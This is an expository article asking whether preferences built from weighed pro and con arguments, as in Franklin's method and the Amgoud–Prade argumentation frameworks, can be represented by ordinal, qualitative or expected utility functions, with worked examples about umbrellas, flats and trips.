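# Whether Preferences Built from Arguments Reduce to a Utility Function

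## What are argument-built preferences, and when does a utility function represent them?

Decision theory usually describes an agent by a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better options. In argument-based decision making, which developed mostly within artificial intelligence, the agent instead collects reasons for and against each option, works out how strong they are, and ranks the options by comparing the reasons. The main theoretical question about this method is whether a utility function represents the resulting ranking, even though the agent did not start from one. If one does, the agent might as well use it and skip the arguments. Otherwise, other people may be able to exploit the agent.

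The best-known procedure for choosing this way is Benjamin Franklin's. In September 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Franklin for advice about a job offer. Franklin declined to advise him and instead described how to decide. The person deciding divides a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and over three or four days lists the motives for and against the step. They then estimate the weight of each motive and cross out sets that seem to balance, such as one pro against one con, one pro against two cons, or two cons against three pros. The motives left over show which side weighs more, and if another day or two brings nothing new of importance, the person acts on that result. Franklin called this "moral or prudential algebra" and admitted that the weights of reasons lack the precision of algebraic quantities.

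Franklin only has to judge which reasons offset each other to reach a preference between taking the step and leaving it. He never has to rate the job on a scale. But each sheet settles only one yes-or-no question. Somebody choosing among three jobs would need three sheets, one for each pair, and nothing in Franklin's letter guarantees that the three verdicts form a consistent ranking.

### Arguments, strength and attack

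Computer scientists took up Franklin's idea late. Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, credit Franklin with it and find almost no earlier attempt to formalize it. Their agent has beliefs, each with a level of certainty, and goals, each with a level of priority. An argument for an option consists of the claim that the option achieves a goal, together with only the beliefs needed to support that claim. An argument against an option has the same form, but its claim is that the option misses a goal.

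Their example is whether to take an umbrella under a cloudy sky. The agent wants above all to stay dry and, less urgently, to avoid carrying things. The argument for taking the umbrella is that it keeps the rain off, and the argument against is that the agent has to carry it. The argument for leaving it at home is that the agent has nothing to carry, and the argument against is that the sky is cloudy, clouds bring rain, and the agent will get wet in the rain without an umbrella. Only this last argument is uncertain, since clouds do not always bring rain.

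The strength of an argument is its rank, set by how certain its premises are, how important its goal is, or both. In *A unified setting for inference and decision*, Amgoud (2012) sets strength to the certainty of the argument's least certain belief or the importance of its goal, whichever is lower. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 has strength 2, so it beats an argument with certainty 1 and importance 5, which has strength 1. Amgoud concedes that this rule is open to discussion because it gives certainty and importance equal weight. The rule also requires certainty and importance to share a common scale, a significant assumption that Amgoud and Prade make openly.

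The arguments and their strengths are not enough to determine a preference. The agent also needs a rule for comparing them, and much of the disagreement about argument-built preferences is over which rule to use. Suppose staying dry has importance 5, avoiding the load has importance 2, the belief that clouds bring rain has certainty 1, and everything else is certain. If the agent prefers the option with the stronger supporting argument, it takes the umbrella, because the strongest argument for taking it has strength 5 and the strongest argument for leaving it has strength 2. If the agent instead prefers the option whose strongest objection is weaker, it leaves the umbrella at home, because the objection to leaving it has strength 1 and the objection to taking it has strength 2. If the certainty of rain rises to 3, the agent takes the umbrella under either rule.

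So far no argument has challenged another. As Amgoud points out, a pro and a con for the same option need not conflict, since the umbrella is both useful and heavy. Conflict arises over beliefs, such as whether it will rain. *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, a survey by Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias for people who build decision-support tools, distinguishes two kinds of attack. A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion (the forecast is for a dry day). An undercutting attack challenges the link between premise and conclusion without disputing the conclusion itself (these clouds are high and thin, a kind that brings no rain).

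*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives the standard account of which arguments survive such attacks. It ignores what the arguments contain and considers only which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A set is admissible if none of its members attack one another and all of them are acceptable with respect to it. A bold agent adopts an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A cautious agent starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that is acceptable with respect to the set so far, and repeats until there is nothing left to add.

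The bold and cautious agents can accept very different sets of arguments. In Dung's small example, one argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Each argument attacks the other. The bold agent can choose between two largest admissible sets, each containing one argument, while the cautious agent accepts neither argument. An agent may therefore start comparing its options with two defensible sets of beliefs or with an empty one, depending on the standard it adopts.

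### Rankings, cycles and gaps

Amgoud describes the last step of the process as putting a "pre-ordering" on the options. A pre-ordering has no cycles by definition, so this description assumes that the preferences have no cycles, which is part of what needs to be shown.

An agent's *preference relation* is the set of all its judgements of the form "a is at least as good as b". The agent strictly prefers a to b if a is at least as good as b but not the other way round, and it is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The relation is *complete* if it compares every two options. It is *transitive* if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is at least as good as c. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the term "preference relation" only for relations with both properties, as economics textbooks often do. Argument-built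 preferences need the broader definition because they may lack one or both properties.

An agent choosing among three flats, a, b and c, cares about rent, light and the commute. The agent ranks them a, b, c on rent, b, c, a on light, and c, a, b on the commute. This is the pattern behind the Condorcet paradox of voting theory, which Osborne and Rubinstein use to show how a seemingly sensible way of forming preferences can go wrong. Each consideration supplies an argument for one flat over another, and the agent can interpret the arguments in several ways.

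If the majority of considerations decides, flat a beats b on rent and commute, b beats c on rent and light, and c beats a on light and commute. This is a *cycle*, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. If one flat counts as at least as good as another only when all three considerations agree, no two flats can be compared. Each pair is then a *gap*, meaning that neither option is at least as good as the other. If rent comes first, and light and commute only break ties, the order is a, b, c. This rule is *lexicographic*, meaning that the most important consideration that separates two options decides between them, regardless of the less important ones.

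A gap is not the same as indifference. Suppose a fourth flat, d, is slightly worse than a on all three counts but ranks the same as a against b and c on each. Under the unanimity rule, a is strictly better than d, and there is a gap between b and each of them. If those gaps were indifference, b would be equal in value to both a and d, so a and d would have to be equal too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a property weaker than transitivity. A relation is *quasi-transitive* if strict preference is transitive, whether or not indifference is. For example, somebody who ignores rent differences of less than 50 euros is indifferent between flats at 900 and 930, and between flats at 930 and 960, but strictly prefers the flat at 900 to the one at 960. These preferences contain no cycles and cover every pair of flats, but they are not transitive.

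People often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that asked respondents to compare each of the 36 pairs formed from nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 respondents by April 2018, only 15% never violated transitivity, and the median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents violated it on a triple in which two of the packages were the same holiday with its features listed in a different order. Many of the consistent sets of answers fit a simple principle, such as looking only at the price, or putting the city first and using the food to break ties. This was only a classroom-style survey, but the pattern makes sense because a rule that lets one consideration dominate is easier to apply consistently across 36 questions than one that weighs all the considerations against each other.

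### When a single number per option is enough

An *ordinal utility function* assigns each option a number so that a's number is at least as large as b's exactly when a is at least as good as b. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive.

A preference represented by a utility function is complete and transitive, because any two numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is transitive. For the converse, suppose the preference is complete and transitive, and let u(a) be the number of options that a is at least as good as, counting a itself. If a is at least as good as b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything b is at least as good as, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If a is not at least as good as b, then by completeness b is strictly better than a. In that case b's count includes every option in a's count and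 also b itself, so u(b) > u(a).

The function in the proof only tallies verdicts that the agent has already reached. It needs no facts about desire, satisfaction, or how much better one option is than another. Any increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and −17, 5, 1000 both represent the lexicographic ranking of the flats. No utility function can represent the cycle, because it would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which no numbers satisfy. Nor can one represent the gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other.

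Some complete and transitive preference relations on infinite sets have no utility function. Suppose each option is a point (x, y) with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and the agent ranks points lexicographically, higher x first and higher y to break ties. This relation has no utility function, a result that Osborne and Rubinstein trace to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gerard Debreu. If it had a utility function u, then for each x, u(x, 1) would be greater than u(x, 0), because (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so the interval between them would contain a rational number. The intervals for different values of x would not overlap, because every point with the larger x is better than every point with the smaller. Choosing a rational from each interval would therefore match every real number between 0 and 1 with a different rational, which is impossible because Cantor proved that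 there are more real numbers in that range than rationals.

Lexicographic rules come naturally to an agent that decides by its most important argument, so Debreu's example might look like an escape from utility functions. It is a narrow one. The trouble comes from having a continuum of values for x with a real choice left over at each, and no finite list of options has that. Osborne and Rubinstein give the contrasting case of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, where a visitor wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The preference is just as lexicographic, and 50 times the row number, minus the column number, plus 1, represents it perfectly. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Debreu for the claim that a complete and transitive relation can lack a utility function even on a finite set. This is a slip, as the tally proves.)

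### What expected utility adds

An ordinal utility function ranks outcomes, but it doesn't determine how to rank gambles over them. For example, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 rank three outcomes in the same order as 0, 1 and 10. With the first set, a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 1, so it is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. With the second set, its expected utility is 5, so it is much better than the middle outcome.

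*Expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what preferences must be like for expected utility to represent them. The options are now lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes, and the preferences over all of them must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy two further axioms:

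- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with any third lottery N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries. If u is one such function, the others are exactly the functions αu + β with α positive, which differ from u only in their zero and unit. Comparisons of utility differences are therefore meaningful, unlike in ordinal utility. If the difference between the best and middle outcomes is nine times the difference between the middle and worst under u, it is nine times under all of these functions.

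Lexicographic agents violate continuity. For example, an agent might put survival strictly first and use money only to break ties. For this agent, surviving with an extra dollar is better than surviving without it, which is better than dying. Continuity requires that some mixture of surviving with the dollar and dying be exactly as good as surviving without the dollar. No such mixture exists, because any chance of death makes the mixture worse.

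Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but an argument-based agent, such as the one with the umbrella, has only levels of certainty, which are positions on an ordered scale. Anyone who wants to redescribe its choices as expected utility must therefore supply the probabilities as well as the utilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both from preferences, but his derivation requires more axioms.

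### What "reduce" can mean

The claim that argument-built preferences reduce to a utility function is therefore at least three claims, and they differ a lot in strength.

Saying that preferences reduce to a utility function may mean only that an ordinal utility function represents them. For finitely many options, this is equivalent to saying that the preferences are complete and transitive, and it leaves open how the agent arrived at them. Osborne and Rubinstein say explicitly that representing a person's preferences by a utility function does not imply that the person derives any of them from it.

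Reduction may mean that the arguments compute a *qualitative utility*, a score on an ordered scale that uses only minimum and maximum, without adding or multiplying. This is a claim about the calculation as well as the result. Amgoud and Prade prove it for the case where neither the beliefs nor the goals contradict one another. In that case, ranking options by their strongest supporting argument agrees with a cautious qualitative utility that decision theorists had already defined and given axioms for. They count this agreement as a merit of their method because the axioms then help justify it. A critic could cite the same theorem to argue that the arguments are unnecessary.

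The claim may instead mean that the preferences maximise expected utility, for some probabilities and some utilities of outcomes. This is trivial if every option leads for certain to its own outcome, because any ordinal utility function then counts as an expected utility, with nothing to average. The claim is substantive when different options can lead to the same outcomes and one set of utilities has to fit the preferences among all the options.

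Qualitative utility and expected utility each imply an ordinal utility function, because both place every option on an ordered scale. But an ordinal utility function does not guarantee either of the other two reductions in any interesting form.

### The dilemma

The case against argument-built preferences is that an agent would do better to start from a utility function, whether or not the preferences it builds from arguments are coherent. If they are coherent, a utility function represents them. Someone who had that function could predict every choice without looking at a single argument, so the arguments seem to add only a roundabout way of maximising utility. If the preferences are incoherent, the agent is liable to make a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that together leave it worse off for certain (a money pump).

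Both halves rely on steps that need defending. If the preferences are coherent, an ordinal utility function represents them on a finite set of options. But the conclusion that nothing has been gained sounds most convincing when "utility" is read as expected utility, which also requires independence and continuity. The conclusion also assumes that representing preferences makes whatever produced them redundant, which no representation theorem shows. If the preferences are incoherent, the threat of exploitation comes from cycles. The flat-hunter who goes by majorities would give up b for a, c for b and a for c, and might pay a little each time.

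But "incoherent" covers more than cycles. The flat-hunter who insists on unanimity has a transitive preference relation with no cycles, which ranks a above d and leaves nearly every other pair unranked. No single utility function represents this relation, although a set of them can if a preference requires all of them to agree. The relation therefore falls under neither half of the dilemma as stated. Strictly, neither do the preferences of the renter who ignores small differences. They are complete and free of cycles, but no ordinal utility function represents them because the renter's indifference is not transitive.

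More arguments would close some gaps in an agent's preferences but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more reflection or information would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that will not close at all, such as the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. An agent whose gaps are all of the first kind will again have a complete preference relation once it has collected enough arguments. With the pyramids and the panda, more arguments may only add reasons on both sides. An agent with lasting gaps has no preference cycle that would lead it to pay for trades that return it to where it started, but it may still end up worse off by its own standards. If it prefers a to d but has no preference against swapping a for b, or b for d, it may trade its way from a to d.

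## Which decision rule results when each option is judged by its strongest argument?

The simplest way to get a preference out of arguments is to judge each option by its strongest argument and ignore the others. In a paper first published in 2004, Amgoud and Prade concluded that an agent that considers only arguments for its options ranks them by a cautious qualitative utility, and that one that considers only arguments against them ranks them by an optimistic one. The first result holds almost exactly as they state it, but the second needs a correction.

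### Building and ranking the arguments

The agent's beliefs are ranked by certainty and its goals by priority, both on the same scale, here 0 to 5. The construction also requires a function that reverses the scale, here n(x) = 5 − x.

In the umbrella example, staying dry still has priority 5 and avoiding the load has priority 2. The belief that clouds bring rain has certainty 1, and every other belief has certainty 5.

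An argument for an option d is a triple (S, C, d), where S is a set of beliefs and C is a set of goals. The beliefs in S must be consistent with choosing d, and together with d they must logically imply every goal in C. S must contain only beliefs needed for this implication, and C must contain every goal that S and d imply. A single argument can therefore cover several goals.

Each argument gets two ratings, a certainty level and a weight. The certainty level is the certainty of the least certain belief in S. The weight is n(x), where x is the priority of the most important goal missing from C, or 5 if no goal is missing. The strength of the argument is the lower of the two ratings.

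The arguments for taking the umbrella and for leaving it at home both have level 5. The argument for taking it leaves out the goal of avoiding the load, which has priority 2, so its weight and strength are both 3. The argument for leaving it at home leaves out the goal of staying dry, so its weight and strength are both 0. The agent takes the umbrella because the argument for taking it is stronger.

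Rating an argument by the goals it misses is unusual, and it affects which option wins. Amgoud instead gives each argument a single goal and rates the argument by that goal's importance. Suppose a wedding guest wants to arrive on time and to deliver the cake intact, both with priority 5. A motorbike would certainly get the guest there on time and certainly ruin the cake. The train would achieve both goals, with certainty 4. The motorbike wins on Amgoud's measure, because its best argument has strength 5 and the train's has strength 4. On Amgoud and Prade's measure, the train wins, because its argument has strength 4 and the motorbike's has strength 0 for missing a goal of the highest priority. The result of choosing the option with the strongest argument therefore depends on how strength is defined.

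### The pessimistic criterion

The criterion that Amgoud and Prade wanted to match doesn't mention arguments. It evaluates an option by going through the possible states of the world, each of them a complete description of how things might turn out. Once the agent has chosen d, a state s has a plausibility π(s), which is n of the certainty of the most certain belief that is false in s. It also has a value μ(s), which is n of the priority of the most important goal that the agent misses in s. If no belief is false, the plausibility is 5, and if the agent misses no goal, the value is 5. The *pessimistic qualitative utility* of d is

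Pes(d) = the minimum, over all states s, of max(μ(s), n(π(s))).

A bad state lowers this score only as far as the state is plausible. If a state has plausibility 0, the maximum for it is 5, so it cannot lower the score at all. Only four states in the umbrella example have any plausibility:

| Choice | Weather | Plausibility π | Value μ | max(μ, n(π)) | min(μ, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | Rain | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
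| Take umbrella | No rain | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave umbrella | Rain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave umbrella | No rain | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The lowest number in the fifth column is 3 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, which are the strengths of the two arguments.

Amgoud and Prade prove that this is no coincidence. Their Theorem 1 links Pes(d) ≥ α to the existence of an argument for d whose strength is α, and its corollary says that Pes(d) equals the strength of the strongest argument for d. (The theorem should say "at least α" in both places. Taking the umbrella has a utility of at least 1, but no argument for it has a strength of exactly 1. The corollary is unaffected.)

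The proof starts by restating the formula in logical terms. Pes(d) is at least α exactly when the beliefs of certainty α or more, together with d, imply every goal of priority higher than n(α). If there is an argument for d of strength at least α, this implication holds, because all the argument's beliefs have certainty α or more and it leaves out no goal of priority higher than n(α). Conversely, if the implication holds, the agent can obtain such an argument by keeping only the beliefs needed for the implication.

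A pessimist in this sense doesn't always take the umbrella. Suppose the agent recognises the clouds as a high, thin kind and believes with certainty 4 that they bring no rain. It then has an argument for leaving the umbrella at home that reaches both goals, with level 4, weight 5 and strength 4, which is higher than the umbrella's 3. If the certainty of a dry day is only 2, the agent takes the umbrella. Merely losing the belief that clouds bring rain would not change the decision, because the pessimist needs a reason to expect a dry day before leaving the umbrella at home.

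### Why a utility function had to exist

Amgoud and Prade define the preference between options without mentioning scores. Option d is at least as good as d' if some argument for d is at least as strong as every argument for d'. This is true exactly when d's strongest argument is at least as strong as the strongest one for d', so the weaker arguments don't affect the result. The rule therefore compares two positions on a single ordered scale, which makes the preference relation complete and transitive.

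This reasoning assumes that every option has an argument. Under the definition, an option with no argument is not at least as good as any option, including itself. Two such options form a gap, since neither is at least as good as the other, although the pessimistic formula gives both the same low score. The obvious repair is to give every option an empty argument, with no beliefs and no goals. Amgoud and Prade's definition of an argument seems to permit this, though they don't count empty arguments in the umbrella example. An empty argument has level 5, and its weight is n of the priority of the agent's most important goal, which is the lowest score the formula can give.

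Nothing in this reasoning depends on pessimism, or even on how strength works. It is an instance of a general lemma:

- If a rule gives each option a score on one ordered scale and ranks the options by their scores, then the preference relation is complete and transitive, and for finitely many options an ordinal utility function represents it.
- If each score also depends only on the option's own arguments, adding or removing other options never changes the ranking of the remaining ones.

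Numbering the scores from worst to best gives the utility function. The second part holds because adding another option doesn't change the arguments for an existing one, so its score stays the same.

An option's score can also be a list instead of a single level. Amgoud lists the strengths of the arguments for each option in decreasing order and compares the lists like words in a dictionary. The better option is the one with the higher strength at the first place the lists differ, or the one with the longer list if the other runs out first. When both rules measure strength in the same way, this lexicographic rule refines the strongest-argument rule, which means it keeps every strict preference and may add more. The lexicographic rule still has a utility function. If no option has more than three arguments, the list 5, 2 can become the number 520 and the list 5, 1, 1 the number 511, and the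 option with the larger number is better.

When there are no conflicts, the 2004 pessimistic ordering is not quite the same as this dictionary ordering, although Amgoud describes it as exactly that. Even with the 2004 measure of strength, the 2004 ordering leaves options tied when their best arguments are equally strong, whereas the dictionary ordering goes on to compare their next arguments.

The lemma covers a large share of the rules someone might propose, and it makes them fairly easy to reduce to an ordinal utility function. It doesn't settle whether these rules can also be rewritten as expected utility. It also doesn't cover rules that never score the options separately, such as counting how many considerations favour one flat over another.

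### Judging options by the objections to them

An optimist, in this theory, judges an option by how well it could plausibly turn out. The *optimistic qualitative utility* is

Opt(d) = the maximum, over all states s, of min(μ(s), π(s)).

In the last column of the table, the highest score is 3 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, so the optimist leaves it at home. If the certainty that clouds bring rain rises from 1 to 3, a dry day has plausibility 2, the score for leaving the umbrella falls to 2, and the optimist takes the umbrella.

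A single argument against an option may show that the agent misses several goals. Its strength is again the lower of its certainty and its importance, and its importance is that of the most important goal missed. Amgoud and Prade use the reverse of this strength, n(strength), which they call the argument's weakness.

The definition for arguments against an option is almost word for word the same as the earlier one. Option d is at least as good as d' if some argument against d is at least as weak as every argument against d'. But this rule compares options by their *weakest* objections, and the second theorem accordingly equates Opt(d) with the weakness of the weakest objection to d. The rule works in the umbrella example only because each option has a single objection.

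Suppose the certainty that clouds bring rain is 3, and the umbrella is borrowed. The agent wants to return it today, a goal of priority 1 that it can achieve only by taking the umbrella along. There are two objections to leaving the umbrella at home. The agent may get wet (strength 3, weakness 2), and it will certainly fail to return the umbrella (strength 1, weakness 4). By the printed definition, leaving the umbrella scores 2 and loses when only the first objection is counted. With both objections, it scores 4 and beats taking the umbrella, which scores 3, so adding a reason against leaving the umbrella makes leaving it the better choice.

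The formula does not give that result. A dry day without the umbrella has plausibility 2 and value 4, so leaving the umbrella still scores 2. The printed definition does even worse with an option that has no objections. Because there is no argument against that option, it cannot be at least as good as anything, and every option with an objection ranks above it.

The repair is to score each option by its strongest objection and give the top score to options with none. Amgoud states the optimistic rule this way in a later paper, where the agent prefers the option whose strongest objection is weaker, compares the next strongest objections if those are tied, and finally prefers the option with fewer objections. *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* (Amgoud and Prade, 2006) and *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) also present both criteria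 as forms of argumentation. Any such presentation of the optimistic criterion must use the strongest objection to agree with the formula when options have several objections. The corrected rule scores each option from its own arguments, so the lemma applies to it too.

One exception remains, because these objections can only target goals that the option is sure to miss. Suppose a set lunch comes with either soup or salad, the kitchen decides which, and a diner wants both, each with priority 5. Nothing implies that the diner will miss the soup or that the diner will miss the salad, so there is no objection to the lunch and it gets the top score. Yet the diner misses one of them in every possible state, so the optimistic utility is 0. To match the formula in such cases, the agent also needs objections that target combinations of goals, such as an argument that the diner cannot have both soup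 and salad. The strength of such an objection would depend on the least important goal in the combination.

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin 2013, first presented in 1998) illustrates how the two attitudes differ with the example of a driver going to a meeting. On one route, the driver will be a little late if there is no traffic jam and very late if there is one. The route's qualitative utility is the median of three levels: the value of being a little late, the value of being very late, and the driver's confidence that there will be no jam. A confident driver treats the route as if the delay will be small, and a driver with no confidence treats it as if there will be a jam. If the confidence level falls between the other two levels, it is the route's utility.

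The pessimist and the optimist differ only in how they measure confidence. The pessimist uses their certainty that the road will be clear, and the optimist uses n of their certainty that it will be jammed. With no information either way, the pessimist's confidence is 0 and the optimist's is 5. Both criteria take a median, whereas expected utility takes an average, so a better outcome in one state often leaves their ratings unchanged.

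### Axioms taken over from decision theory

Amgoud and Prade deliberately matched their rule to the pessimistic criterion to keep the benefit of its axioms. In *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems*, Amgoud and Vesic (2010) likewise studied an argument-based version of the pessimistic criterion, mainly because the criterion is well known and has an axiomatic justification.

Dubois and colleagues supply such a justification in the style of Savage. Their options are acts, which assign an outcome to each state. A preference relation over all acts fits the pessimistic formula, for some plausibilities and some values of outcomes, if it satisfies five axioms:

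- The relation is complete and transitive.
- The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- Replacing an outcome with a better one in some states never makes an act worse.
- If g and h are both better than f, then so is the act that yields, in each state, the worse of g's and h's outcomes.
- If f is better than g and also better than some fixed outcome y, then f is still better than g after y replaces every outcome of g that is worse than y.

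For the optimistic criterion, the last two axioms swap roles. The agent must satisfy the axiom about improving acts in full, but the axiom about worsening them only in its restricted form.

The fourth axiom is the contentious one. An agent that maximises expected money prefers a bet that pays 100 euros on heads and nothing on tails to a sure 10 euros, and prefers the reverse bet to the 10 euros too. Whichever way the coin lands, the worse of the two bets pays nothing, so the axiom would require this agent to prefer nothing to 10 euros. The pessimist satisfies the axiom by preferring the 10 euros to both bets, since losing is fully plausible in each. Somebody who finds either bet attractive has no reason to accept the axiom, and for them the agreement with pessimistic utility is weak support for the arguments.

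Dubois and colleagues also point out that qualitative utility of this general kind violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what those outcomes are. Suppose two trips are worth 4 and 3 if the flight leaves, and the agent considers a cancellation just as plausible as a departure. If a cancellation is worth 1, the pessimist is indifferent between the trips, because both score 1. If the airline's compensation makes a cancellation worth 5, the pessimist strictly prefers the first trip, by 4 to 3. The preference therefore depends on the value of a cancellation, even though that value is the same for both trips.

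The axioms cannot show that deliberating with arguments makes preferences coherent, because the first axiom already assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory*, a fuller account of the same approach, also starts from a complete preordering of the acts. In the argument-based version, completeness comes from using a common scale for certainty and priority, which Dubois and colleagues call a strong assumption. They report that an attempt to relax it led to decision methods that were "either indecisive or very risky".

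The reduction is also unsurprising because the agent has, in effect, a utility function over outcomes before it builds any arguments. Its ranked goals determine the value μ(s) of every state, and Amgoud and Prade themselves call μ an ordinal utility function. The arguments combine μ with the agent's beliefs to produce a second utility function, over options. This construction is therefore poor evidence that preferences built from arguments *turn out* to have a utility function, since it starts with one. Amgoud and Prade's 2006 paper gives a different reason for using arguments, which is that a formula condenses the whole decision and leaves its user unable to see why one option is better than another.

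### When the beliefs contradict one another

Both theorems require consistent beliefs and consistent goals. Amgoud and Prade note that the method still makes sense when the goals conflict, but if the beliefs conflict, the agent must first decide which arguments to trust. They add arguments for beliefs. Each is a set of beliefs that implies another belief, and it is as certain as the least certain belief in the set. Such an argument can attack an argument for an option by contradicting one of the beliefs used in it or one of the goals the option is supposed to achieve. An argument survives if it is at least as certain as its attackers or if other surviving arguments defend it.

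The agent then applies the strongest-argument rule to the surviving arguments only. (Taken literally, the definition lets two equally certain arguments with contradictory conclusions both survive, because each counts as able to defend itself. Dung's cautious agent would accept neither.)

The ranking of options with at least one surviving argument is as complete and transitive as before, but options with none are harder to rank. Suppose an agent wants coffee and knows of two cafés, and the only argument for going to either is that it is probably open, with certainty 2. The agent then reads notices that both are closed today, and trusts them with certainty 4, so neither café has a surviving argument. Amgoud and Prade call such options rejected and rank only the options that still have an accepted argument, which leaves both cafés unranked. Giving each option an empty argument would instead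 tie the cafés at the lowest score, since an empty argument contains no belief or goal that another argument could attack.

Vesic (2008), in *An abstract argumentation framework for decision making*, objects to separating the two steps because arguments for bad options can then be accepted, when the accepted arguments are supposed to support the good ones. Vesic lets arguments for rival options attack one another, since the agent can choose only one option, and Amgoud and Vesic develop the same idea. An option is acceptable if every defensible set of arguments contains the same argument for it, and negotiable if some of these sets contain an argument for it but no single argument for it is in all of them. It is non-supported if it never had an argument, and rejected if it had arguments but all of them failed. The agent ranks the options in that order, so any two options can be compared, and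 the two closed cafés tie.

Amgoud and Vesic present this system as the counterpart of the pessimistic criterion, but the two can differ below the top of the ranking. Suppose the strongest argument for one flat has strength 5, the strongest for a second has strength 4, a third flat has no argument, and no belief is in dispute. The argument for the first flat defeats the argument for the second, so the second flat is rejected. It therefore ranks below the third flat, whereas the pessimistic criterion ranks it above the third.

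Oddly, a new argument for one option can also lead an agent to reject both. In one of Amgoud and Vesic's examples, the first option has two arguments and the second has one, which a belief has undermined, so the agent strictly prefers the first. The agent then receives a new argument for the second option that cannot be compared in strength with the arguments for the first. The opposing arguments now defeat each other, and a cautious agent accepts none of them, so both options are rejected and rank equally.

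The scores in this system no longer depend only on an option's own arguments, so the second part of the lemma fails. Suppose an agent choosing between a and b has one argument for each, and the argument for a is stronger. The agent accepts the argument for a and strictly prefers a to b. Then a third option c appears, with an argument whose strength is not comparable with either of the others. The arguments for a and c defeat each other, so a cautious agent accepts no argument, and a and b tie. One ordinal utility function represents the agent's preferences before c appears and another represents them afterwards, but no single function represents both, even though the agent has learned nothing new about a or b.

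## Can such rules be rewritten as expected utility?

Any rule that scores each option on one ordered scale has an ordinal utility function. Expected utility also requires a single set of probabilities and utilities that fits every comparison. The pessimistic and optimistic criteria don't meet this requirement, but more discriminating versions of both do.

### How a shared outcome hides other differences

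The pessimist in the previous section was indifferent between two trips, worth 4 and 3 if the flight left, because both were worth only 1 if it was cancelled. Yet the first trip *dominates* the second, meaning it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Conversely, if two trips are both worth 5 in fine weather, and fine weather is fully plausible, the optimist is indifferent between them even if one is worth 4 in the rain and the other 0.

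Researchers call this the *drowning effect*. One extreme outcome that two options share hides every other difference between them. Ties are also common. Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2019) assume in *New directions in ordinal evaluation* that people cannot make sense of more than about seven levels of absolute worth. On a seven-level scale, a hundred options fall into at most seven classes, with no preference between options in the same class.

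One repair is to ignore the states in which two options have the same outcome and compare their worst outcomes in the remaining states. The repaired rule ranks the trips correctly, but it is quasi-transitive but not transitive, so it has no ordinal utility function. Suppose there are two states, and option a has the values (0, 1), b has (1, 0) and c has (0, 2). Option c beats a, because they differ only in the second state, where c has the higher value. Yet a ties with b, and b ties with c, because each of these pairs differs in both states and every option's worst value is 0.

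*Leximin*, a refinement of the minimum rule, avoids this problem. It sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the sorted lists. The option with the better worst outcome wins. If the worst outcomes are equal, the second-worst outcomes decide, and so on. *Leximax*, a refinement of the maximum rule, sorts the outcomes from best to worst and compares the best ones first. Under either rule, two options tie only if their sorted lists are identical, so an option never ties with one that it dominates. In this simple form, both rules treat all states as equally plausible.

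### Turning leximin into expected utility

In *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) showed that refinements of this kind can be rewritten as expected utilities. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the possible outcomes are good, medium and bad, with utilities 0, −1 and −3. If we ignore which outcome occurs in which state, there are six possible pairs. The table lists them in leximin order.

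| Outcomes | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | Good | 0 |
| Good, medium | Medium | −0.5 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | −1 |
| Good, bad | Bad | −1.5 |
| Medium, bad | Bad | −2 |
| Bad, bad | Bad | −3 |

Expected utility falls with every row, so it reproduces the leximin order of all six pairs. The minimum rule distinguishes only three classes.

The utility of the bad outcome matters only when comparing two medium outcomes with one good and one bad outcome. Leximin ranks the two medium outcomes higher, and expected utility gives the same ranking as long as the bad outcome has a utility below −2. At −2 the two pairs tie, and at −1.5 their order reverses. With n equally likely states, the bad outcome needs a utility below −n, because it has to outweigh a medium outcome in every state.

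Numbers are called *big-stepped* when the gaps between them are so wide that one item at a level outweighs all the items at lower levels together. For leximax, the widest gap has to be at the top of the scale. Utilities of 3, 1 and 0 for good, medium and bad give the leximax order, in which a good outcome and a bad one together beat two medium ones.

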